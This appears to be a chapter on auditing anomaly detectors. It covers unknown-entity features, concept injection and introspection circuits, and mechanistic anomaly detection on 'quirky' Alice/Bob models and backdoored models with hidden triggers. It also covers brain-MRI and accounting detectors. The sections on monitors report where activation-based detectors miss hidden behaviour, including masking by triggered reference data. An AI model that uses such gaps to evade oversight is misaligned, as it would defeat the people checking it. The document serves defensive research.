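A model can give its usual answer about a strange input even when its activations are unusual, as happened with the pictures of five-legged mammals. An auditor who can read a model's activations can look for such differences, and one who can also change the activations can test whether the model's answers depend on those differences.

### The familiarity hypothesis

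An early idea of what a signal of unfamiliarity might look like comes from image classifiers. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and picks the class with the highest. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the activations z_j in the layer before:

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j

A simple detector flags an image when the classifier's highest logit is low. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that this works mainly because an image from a new class lacks familiar features, so the network doesn't need to detect anything new. Suppose the "dog" logit is the sum of three feature activations, for fur, snout and tail. A dog activates them at 3, 2 and 2, which gives a logit of 7. A sofa activates only the fur feature, at 1, which gives a logit of 1. If the logits for the other classes are also low, the detector flags the sofa, even though the network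 has no feature specific to sofas.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and then showed it all ten. On average, about ten features had activations above 1 for pictures from the six known classes, compared with only about six for pictures from the other four. To test whether the missing features describe the object or the background, the researchers blurred only the object in photographs where it was outlined. A feature that changes when the object is blurred must depend on the object. In the photograph from an unfamiliar class with the lowest maximum logit, such features lowered the logit by about 7.5. Of this, 6.2 came from the weakening of features that normally support the class.

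If a network detects foreign objects by the absence of familiar features, hiding a familiar object should make it look foreign. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC for separating known from foreign objects fell from 0.671 to 0.540. Training on more classes should also improve detection, because it gives the network more features that can be missing. With ten known and ten foreign classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 other classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten original logits. The larger training set also contained many more images, which may account for part of the gain.

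The hypothesis predicts that detectors will miss two kinds of anomaly. A photograph that shows a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one has a high logit, so the detector doesn't flag it. The detector should also miss a new category that shares most of its features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake such categories for ones they trained on.

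### Reading and changing activations

A language model keeps a long list of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Every layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The individual numbers seldom have an obvious meaning, so researchers often rewrite the list with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

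x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Here x is the list, b is a constant, d_j is a direction and a_j is its strength. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of a_j that are not zero)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the price of using another direction. The autoencoders that detect anomalies squeeze an input into a shorter list. A sparse autoencoder uses a longer one but keeps nearly all of it at zero. The one that Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) use in *HalluSAE* turns about 3,600 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "unknown person" is an interpretation.

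Finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Steering tests this by adding a chosen amount of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + α d_j

If the answer changes, and random directions of the same size don't change it in the same way, the later layers respond to that direction.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked models from Google's Gemma 2 family for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each kind of name, they scored each feature as the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. They then chose the feature with the highest minimum score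 across the four kinds, so a feature that scored 0.5 on all four would beat one that scored 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth.

The feature chosen for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on "Michael Joordan", while a matching feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan". The last two names differ by one letter, so they make a counterfactual pair. A name counted as unknown if the model failed the questions about it, even if the name was in the training data. But the unknown-name features were also more active, and the known-name features less active, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

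Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, so adding them took the model well outside its normal range. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested.

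The features seem to act partly on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads retrieve facts about a name, and these attended less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name.

When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for unknown names. An auditor who relied on that answer would miss a signal in the activations. Another feature, measured just before the model answered, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. Chen and colleagues later fitted an external detector to a small set of features in Gemma 2 9B and outperformed earlier methods on two question sets.

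In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how similar features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Features that promote this "can't answer" response appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport.

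This circuit resembles what the familiarity hypothesis describes, because it signals unfamiliarity by default until something familiar switches that signal off. Haiku's features for unknown names also seem to be active for any name until something suppresses them. An auditor who finds an "unknown" feature therefore can't assume that it detects novelty.

A model can treat a name as familiar and still give a wrong answer about it. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports a similar result in Arabic, a language that Ferrando and colleagues hadn't tested. The model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering affected this false answer as it would a true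 one.

The two accounts don't fully agree. Ferrando and colleagues could make Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a well-known basketball player by adding the unknown-name feature, but activating the corresponding features in Haiku was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The Anthropic researchers also needed strong interventions, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

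### Injecting a concept

In concept injection, the researcher makes the model's activations unusual but keeps the input ordinary, whereas an unknown name is itself an unusual input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that represents the word's concept. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector to the residual stream in some trials, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

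A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the right concept before using the word in any other way. The order requirement rules out cases where the model detects the injection by noticing its own odd output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

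Many failures resemble the gap between activations and answers in the tests on names. With "ocean" injected, one response denied any injected thought, then said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The model also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

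### Gates and evidence carriers

A team in the Anthropic Fellows Program traced the mechanism in a smaller open model, Gemma3-27B, and published the results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials for each. The model reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely by concept. It was at least 90% for 55 concepts, including garlic (100%), and zero for 63, including irony, silk and mirrors.

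The team split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, the threshold at which a linear classifier best separated the two groups of vectors. This gave 242 detected and 258 undetected concepts. A concept that the model reported in 30% of trials therefore counts as undetected.

A single direction that makes the model say "yes" would explain only part of why it detects some concepts and not others. The team tested this by swapping parts of the vectors between the detected and undetected groups. Giving detected concepts the undetected group's values along the direction that best represents the average difference between the groups lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that direction lowered it to 44.4%, so the rest of the vector matters too. The team also took pairs of detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once with each sign.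 If a single direction decided the answer, at most one of the two injections could trigger a report, but in 23.3% of pairs both did.

To find the features involved, they used transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder imitates one of the model's processing blocks and expresses what the block does as a sum of sparse features. The circuit they found has two stages:

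- *Gate features*, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the model towards answering "no". They are typically most active when nothing has been injected, and their activity falls as the injection gets stronger.
- *Evidence carriers*, most common just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress the gates. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

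An injection activates carriers, which suppress gates and so weaken the default "no". The team tested each link by changing activations. When they reset the top-ranked gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

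Resetting the gates had less effect on whether the model could name the concept. When the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept in 57.7% of trials with the gates untouched and 46.2% with them reset. Detecting that something is odd and identifying it therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms.

This circuit and the one for names both have a default that evidence can switch off, but the defaults are opposite. Haiku's default is that it can't answer, so it refuses unnecessarily when the evidence of familiarity is weak. Gemma misses an anomaly when the signs of an injection are weak, because its default is that nothing unusual has happened.

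The familiarity hypothesis also fits injections less well. An injected concept is one the model has learned, placed where it doesn't fit the context, and the carriers respond to its presence. Disturbances without a learned meaning seem harder to detect. Lindsey had to make random vectors much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported any, and even then it reported only 9 of 100. However, reversed concept vectors, which also have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones at a suitable strength.

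### Disputes over what the model detects

Some of the apparent detection could come from a general shift towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Llama-3.1-8B, injections shifted answers to both kinds of question towards "yes", which makes the usual test unreliable for that model. According to the paper, larger models may not have this problem. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

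In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the affected position or "none". They used this format instead of yes-or-no questions. They read the answer from the probabilities of the first output token, so no second model had to judge a written response. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

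| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was below that when the injected vectors were random ones of the same size, which again suggests that learned concepts are easier to detect than random disturbances. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the model had located best in a preliminary round. The results also depended heavily on how the positions were labelled. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time.

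Zou and colleagues found that, in each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any position in these answers, and one or two heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. This supports the idea of a gate but places it in different components than *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did. That paper found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma3-27B and traced detection mainly to blocks that process each token separately. The findings may be compatible, because Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads together, used smaller models, and set a task that requires attention heads to move information about position between tokens.

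Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what models detect when they report an injected concept. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. The researchers therefore added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may have a general anomaly detector and no special awareness of their own activations.

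This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but a general anomaly detector is what an auditor of unusual inputs would hope to find. In practice, though, the auditor couldn't tell from such a report whether the prompt or an intervention caused it.

### What post-training contributes

Before post-training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its reports did not indicate whether one had occurred. After post-training, the false positive rate was 0% and the detection rate was about 38%. The main gate also responded much less to injections in the base model. Lindsey similarly found that no base model reported injections more reliably than chance.

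To find out which stage of training makes the difference, the Fellows team turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a snapshot after each stage. After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its loss for a pair is

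−log σ( β [Δ_better − Δ_worse] )

where Δ is how much the log-probability of a response has risen since this stage began, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β is a constant. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the better response gains 5 and the worse one loses 5, it falls to 0.31. The model thus learns from the contrast between the responses, which imitation doesn't provide.

The team then ran their own versions of the training. Nearly all started from the snapshot after supervised fine-tuning and used the same 5,000 pairs. The figures are detection rates minus false positive rates, in percentage points.

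| Training | Difference |
|---|---|
| Official snapshot after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official snapshot after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with randomly swapped labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with all labels reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the better responses | −13.5 |
| Imitating only the worse responses | −16.2 |

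A negative figure means that the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were some. Much of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms, since the official DPO snapshot was the first with a false positive rate near zero.

This is a retraining test like the ones on chest X-rays, and it isolates the cause unusually well. Training the model to imitate the better responses exposes it to many of the same texts as DPO, but only DPO produces discrimination. The subject of the pairs matters less, since training on pairs from a single area, such as code, mathematics or safety, gave differences between +3.8 and +14.9. So a model can learn to detect an injection without training examples about injections, and an auditor who searched the training data for them could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

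The result depends on the settings, though. The advantage in OLMo disappeared with β at 0.5. When the team applied DPO to the base version of Gemma3-27B, the best difference was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained model. The study doesn't explain how contrastive training produces the gates.

Post-training can also hide the signal it helps to create. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and many also learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. The team removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations and injected concepts at half the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another test, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations at all times. This raised detection of concepts outside the vector's training set by 74.7 percentage points and caused no false positives.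 The unmodified model may therefore answer "no" more because it has learned to deny such things than because it lacks evidence.

Ferrando and colleagues found known-name features using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same directions also changed refusals in the chat model. They infer that post-training reused features the model had already learned in pre-training.

### What a traced circuit adds to an audit

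A behavioural test shows that a model missed an anomaly, and a traced circuit can show where the signal was lost. For example, Gemma3-27B never reported an injection of the concept "monuments". When the Fellows team reset the evidence carriers for that concept, the main gate became more active, so the carriers had been suppressing the gate, but too weakly for the model to report the injection. A lower threshold could let the model report a weak signal like this one, but a missing signal probably requires different training.

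Circuits might also reveal what a model treats as familiar. A forum post, *Enumerating objects a model "knows" using entity-detection features*, proposes finding the circuit that recognises known names and then computing which inputs would trigger it. An auditor without the training data could use such a list as a partial substitute, though the Karpathy example shows that a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong.

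All of this requires the model's weights, and the work on Gemma also relied on transcoders that Google had published. Few developers release transcoders, which is the main reason the team did most of its work on one model. A transcoder only approximates the original computation, so some of the features may not match what the model does. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment directly because outsiders have no access to the activations of Claude models.

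Injections are also artificial, since no user can add a vector to the residual stream by typing. Nobody has shown that the same gates respond to a forged invoice or an odd login record. The 0% false positive rate applies only to prompts that number the trial from 1 to 10. Changing the number to "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report an injected thought about apples when there was none.

The hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers also limit what an auditor can learn. Each has a small effect, and resetting the top-ranked ones lowered the detection rate only modestly. An auditor can identify the few gates where the evidence comes together but can't give a short list of the features that caused a particular report. The circuit also doesn't show which training texts gave rise to those features.

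## Anomaly detectors that read a model's activations

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and explains only one behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the more modest goal of flagging cases where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, compared with how it handles a reference set of trusted inputs. This doesn't require first working out what the model did.

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what information a model holds when people can't rely on its answers. In Christiano's example, a diamond lies in a vault and a model predicts what the security cameras will show. In every reference case, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber replaces the diamond with a good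 fake, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, so its output looks normal. But it now makes that prediction for a different reason, and the detector is meant to flag the change.

The detectors in earlier sections flag unusual inputs. A mechanistic detector should ignore a strange input that the model handles normally, and flag an ordinary-looking one that the model handles strangely. Christiano hoped to do this by finding a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on the reference set and testing whether it also covers the new case. However, "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, as Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Most experiments therefore apply a statistical outlier test to the model's activations instead, assuming that unusual processing produces unusual activations.

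### Alice and Bob

Testing such a detector requires a model that is known to answer in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a set of them at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group:

1. They collected twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each question had a correct answer and an answer produced by a fallible rule. In addition, for example, the rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. For product reviews, the rule looks for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones.
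2. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow the rule when "Bob" did. With eight base models and twelve question sets, this gave 96 "quirky" models.
3. They fitted a detector using only Alice's easy questions, from the easiest quarter of each set.
4. They tested whether the detector gave Bob's hard questions higher anomaly scores than Alice's hard questions.

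The move from easy to hard questions imitates the practical problem that people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to the hardest ones. The detector therefore has to respond to the difference between Alice and Bob but not to the difference between easy and hard questions.

Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict Alice's answers. They then combined the classifiers' outputs for each question into a list and measured each list's Mahalanobis distance from the lists for Alice's easy questions. With the best classifiers, the average AUROC was 0.95 and varied little between the base models.

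Every normal prompt contained "Alice", though, so a detector could succeed by responding to that word's absence. For a follow-up with the model Mistral 7B, EleutherAI therefore used a group of Alice-like names and a group of Bob-like names. The reference set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used only names that weren't in it. This made detection harder on some question sets. Among detectors that scored one question at a time, the best used the Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves and had an average AUROC of 0.87.

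### Attribution features and a second model

EleutherAI also tried features that are closer to the idea of a mechanism. Attribution patching estimates how much a part of the model contributes to an answer. Suppose an attention head has activations a on this question and ā on average, and g is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to those activations. Replacing a with ā would then change the score by roughly

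gᵀ(ā − a)

If Bob's answers depend on different heads than Alice's, these estimates should differ even where the activations look alike. But the best attribution detectors averaged about 0.85, and combining attributions with activations didn't beat activations alone. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the new methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

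EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and set aside another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check them. It found that the detectors worked about as well on Llama as on Mistral for arithmetic, but poorly for everything else. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for both models. The AUROCs below all use the density-based local outlier factor as the anomaly score.

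| Questions | Activations, Mistral | Activations, Llama | Attribution, Mistral | Attribution, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.853 | 0.537 |
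| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.957 | 0.553 |
| Tone of reviews | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.432 | 0.659 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.642 | 0.410 |

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that was effective across all models and tasks. When the task was judging whether one sentence implies another, detectors using attribution did far better than those using activations, but only with Mistral. When the task was judging the tone of reviews, they did worse with Mistral and better with Llama. A developer who chose a detector by its results on one model could easily choose the wrong one for the other.

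Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. On the test questions about science, hemispheres and implication, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was no odd behaviour to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". The detectors' clearest failures with Llama were therefore on the questions about city populations and the tone of reviews.

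Some of the high scores are doubtful too. Mistral hardly learned to use Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the activation detector separated the two groups almost perfectly. It was probably responding to the names or to something the model associates with them. Detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work when the output alone can't distinguish the groups, but a detector that only recognised the names would produce the same result.

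### The distance between Alice and Bob

EleutherAI looked for a property of the models that could explain where detection worked. For each layer, they divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob by the total variance of the activations:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups together. This ratio predicted the success of the Mahalanobis detector well, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception.

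An invented example shows why the total variance matters. Suppose each question produces 100 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and Bob's questions differ from Alice's only in one activation, which is 2 higher on average. A detector that used only this activation would have an AUROC of 0.92. The Mahalanobis distance gives all 100 equal weight, so random variation in the other 99 hides most of the difference, and its AUROC is about 0.58. If the difference is 6, its AUROC rises to about 0.94. With equally many questions from Alice and Bob, S is 0.04 when the difference is 2 and 0.33 when it is 6.

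More elaborate detectors had the same dependence. EleutherAI transformed Llama's activations with a normalizing flow and with a sparse autoencoder, and got about the same results as with the Mahalanobis distance on the original activations. Across question sets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, so attribution provides some separate information, though nobody found a way to combine the two that helped.

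Such a detector therefore inherits the geometry of the model whose activations it reads. On city populations, with the same reference questions and scoring formula, the AUROC was 0.987 with Mistral and 0.581 with Llama. Part of this gap may come from the anomaly itself, because Llama switched less strongly between the two ways of answering. But strong switching wasn't enough for detection, since the activation detectors also did badly on reviews, where Mistral clearly followed Bob's rule. Results had varied little across the eight base models in the original experiment, so the dependence on the model may only become visible once the names no longer reveal the answer.

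The watched model's training thus becomes part of the detector's training prior, much as the ImageNet photographs do for PatchCore. The reference set matters too. In one of Mistral's middle layers, activations for the population questions varied most along a direction that separated Alice from Bob, and second most along one that separated easy questions from hard ones. If the two differences had lain along the same direction, Alice's hard questions could have looked like Bob's. An auditor who had the reference questions and the formula, but not the model, couldn't tell whether the two differences shared a direction.

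Having the model may not be enough either, because computing S requires labelled examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels. The best one was the variance of the model's outputs, which explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

Image models may be easier to assess in advance. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the Mahalanobis distance failed to flag 58.2% of foreign pictures with one image network and 31.3% with a similar one. The paper attributes much of the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary more than the bell-curve assumption allows. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that a short summary of the features of normal pictures strongly predicts how well the distance will work. An auditor could compute that summary without any anomalies. Whether something similar would work for language models is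 an open question.

### Whole batches and low stakes

Detection improves when the detector can score a whole batch of test questions at once. In the invented example, if half the batch comes from Bob, the one activation that matters has a variance of 2 instead of 1, which helps the detector identify it. The quantum entropy score, EleutherAI's best method for batches, uses this idea. It rescales the batch so that the reference set would have the same spread in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the batch varies most. Its average AUROC was 0.94 with Mistral and 0.79 with Llama. Johnston and colleagues reported averages of 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance.

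This works because all of Bob's answers follow one rule, so they tend to shift the activations in the same way. EleutherAI points out that the advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples of them. A batch score also comes too late to stop the first harmful answer.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low. A developer could use one to filter training data and would lose little by discarding some good examples. The developer could also collect anomalies over time and use them to improve the detector. When a single miss would be a disaster, the detector has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs, which they think will probably require better detectors and better tests. Their test models follow simple, artificial rules, so they advise against assuming that the scores carry over to real tasks. EleutherAI was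 more pessimistic about the Llama results and gave the work a lower priority. Llama had clearly learned odd behaviour overall, but the detectors couldn't reliably find it.

### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

A newer method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of reading its activations. After each change, it records how strongly the model still favours its original answer to each input. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should weaken both. An input whose record correlates poorly with those of the reference set gets a high anomaly score.

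On Alice and Bob's addition questions, this method had an AUROC of 1.0. That is weak evidence of an advance, because the test questions were no harder than the training ones, and earlier activation detectors had scored about 1.0 on addition even with a change in difficulty. In a more informative test, Keenan and colleagues trained a model to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, barely better than guessing. However, anyone reading the replies would have spotted these anomalies, unlike Bob's wrong sums.

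The method still depends on the reference set. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes it give a wrong label. When 5% of the reference pictures contained the same trigger, a form of masking reduced the AUROC of the most accurate version from 0.997 to 0.878. Reference pictures with a different trigger had no effect. The method also takes about 12 seconds per input on a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations.

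Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second, publicly available model as part of the reference. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small collection of harmless texts. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations. The harmless texts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the second model doesn't learn it, and prompts that do trigger it produce a large difference.

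Haselhorst and colleagues report that this method reliably exposed hidden behaviour, both in models they had trained and in other people's models. Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also got high scores, which helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. But the second model may also fail to learn harmless skills that the texts don't cover, and an auditor would have to tell those apart from hidden behaviour.

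## Comparing errors across groups and types of anomaly

An auditor who can neither retrain a detector nor read a model's activations can still run the detector on cases already known to be normal or anomalous. The auditor can then compare false positive rates between groups of people or sources of data, and compare the share of each type of anomaly that the detector catches.

Comparing low error rates across groups requires many cases. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of normal cases in one group and 1% in another. With 100 normal cases from each group, the auditor should expect two false alarms in the first and one in the second, a difference that chance could easily reverse. With 10,000 from each, the expected numbers are 200 and 100, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

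### False alarms in healthy brains

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, which Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers published in December 2025, makes this comparison for detectors of brain lesions. They trained six detectors on MRI scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. They trained each detector separately on two common kinds of scan, using 2,976 T1-weighted and 2,972 T2-weighted images. Some detectors rebuild the image, and others, such as PatchCore, rely on features learned from ImageNet.

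Each detector scores every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The researchers chose one threshold per detector, using about 92 separate scans that showed tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or damaged white matter. They picked the threshold with the best average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the flagged region A and the true lesion B:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

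If a detector flags 100 voxels and 40 of them fall within a 60-voxel lesion, the Dice score is 80/160, or 0.5.

They then tested the detectors on 725 healthy people from a study of ageing. With every detector, the share of healthy voxels wrongly flagged rose with age and was higher for men than for women. The most accurate detectors were among those with the smallest differences. In scans of brain tumours, however, the Dice score fell significantly with age for only one detector. A benchmark of only tumour patients would therefore have missed most of the age effect.

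Frotscher and colleagues attribute the age effect to normal changes in the ageing brain. But well over half of the training scans came from two projects that study children and young adults, so the detectors also had fewer scans of older brains to learn from. Either could cause the effect, and telling them apart would require a retraining experiment like the one on chest X-rays, but one that varies the mix of ages in the training data.

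False positive rates on healthy people also varied by scanner. They were generally highest for scans from 1.5-tesla machines, which have weaker magnets and were rare in the training data. To measure the scanner's effect on lesion detection, the researchers used scans of stroke patients and compared familiar with unfamiliar scanners only among patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue, because small lesions are harder to find. One set of scans, from unidentified scanners, happened to contain mostly small lesions, so without this matching its low scores would have looked like an effect of the scanners. With lesion size matched, most of the detectors that rebuild images did worse on large lesions from unfamiliar scanners. Most feature-based detectors showed little decline, though they were bad at finding small lesions on any scanner.

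Most of the detectors performed little better when trained on nearly 3,000 healthy scans than on 92. But this experiment changed the amount of data and didn't repeat the comparisons by age and sex, so the mix of people in the training set may still matter.

### Ninety-eight hits of one kind

A detector can also be good at finding one type of anomaly and miss the rest. This matters in accounting, where a ledger may hold hundreds of thousands of postings and an accountant has time to check perhaps a hundred. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, ran nine detectors on the ledgers of four companies. They altered 1.5% of the postings to create five types of irregularity:

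- an extreme amount
- an extreme payment period
- an account that the company had never used
- a never-used contra account, which is the account on the other side of the posting
- an unusual pair of accounts

On the largest ledger, with 279,975 postings, PCA, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder each placed an average of 98 altered postings in their top 100. At least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to never-used accounts, so an accountant working through the list would have checked the same risk almost a hundred times and hardly looked at the others. A nearest-neighbour detector placed only 34 altered postings in its top 100, but they covered at least two types of anomaly.

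Gronewald and colleagues propose a measure that gives no further credit for a type once it has filled its fair share of the list:

FSR = (1/T) Σ min(f_t, c_t) / c_t

T is the number of types, f_t is the number of hits of type t, and c_t is that type's fair share. For a list of 100 items and five types, c_t is 20. If a type has fewer than 20 anomalies, the other types divide the remainder. A list with 96 hits of one type and 2 of another scores (1 + 0.1)/5 = 0.22. A list with 17 hits of each of two types scores (0.85 + 0.85)/5 = 0.34, although it has only about a third as many hits.

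By this measure, the nearest-neighbour detector beat the other three on the largest ledger. The measure changed which detector ranked first on three of the four ledgers, but the extreme case of 98 hits comes from only one. The ranking also depends on treating all five types as equally important. An accountant worried mainly about never-used accounts could reasonably prefer the list with 98 hits.

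The list is lopsided because the researchers represented accounts and contra accounts differently. They gave each account its own column, with a 1 for postings that use the account and a 0 for all others. A posting to a previously unused account therefore creates a column with a single 1, which the detectors can't reconstruct from the rest of the ledger. For contra accounts, they recorded how often each one occurs and gave only the 20 most common ones their own columns, so a previously unused contra account looks like any legitimate one that occurs once.

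An account that has never appeared before is the same irregularity in the account field and the contra account field. On the three smaller ledgers, PCA and the two autoencoders found every never-used account within the first 100 postings, but no detector on any ledger found more than 15% of the never-used contra accounts. Another autoencoder, which learned its own encoding of the account field, found at most 20% of the never-used accounts.

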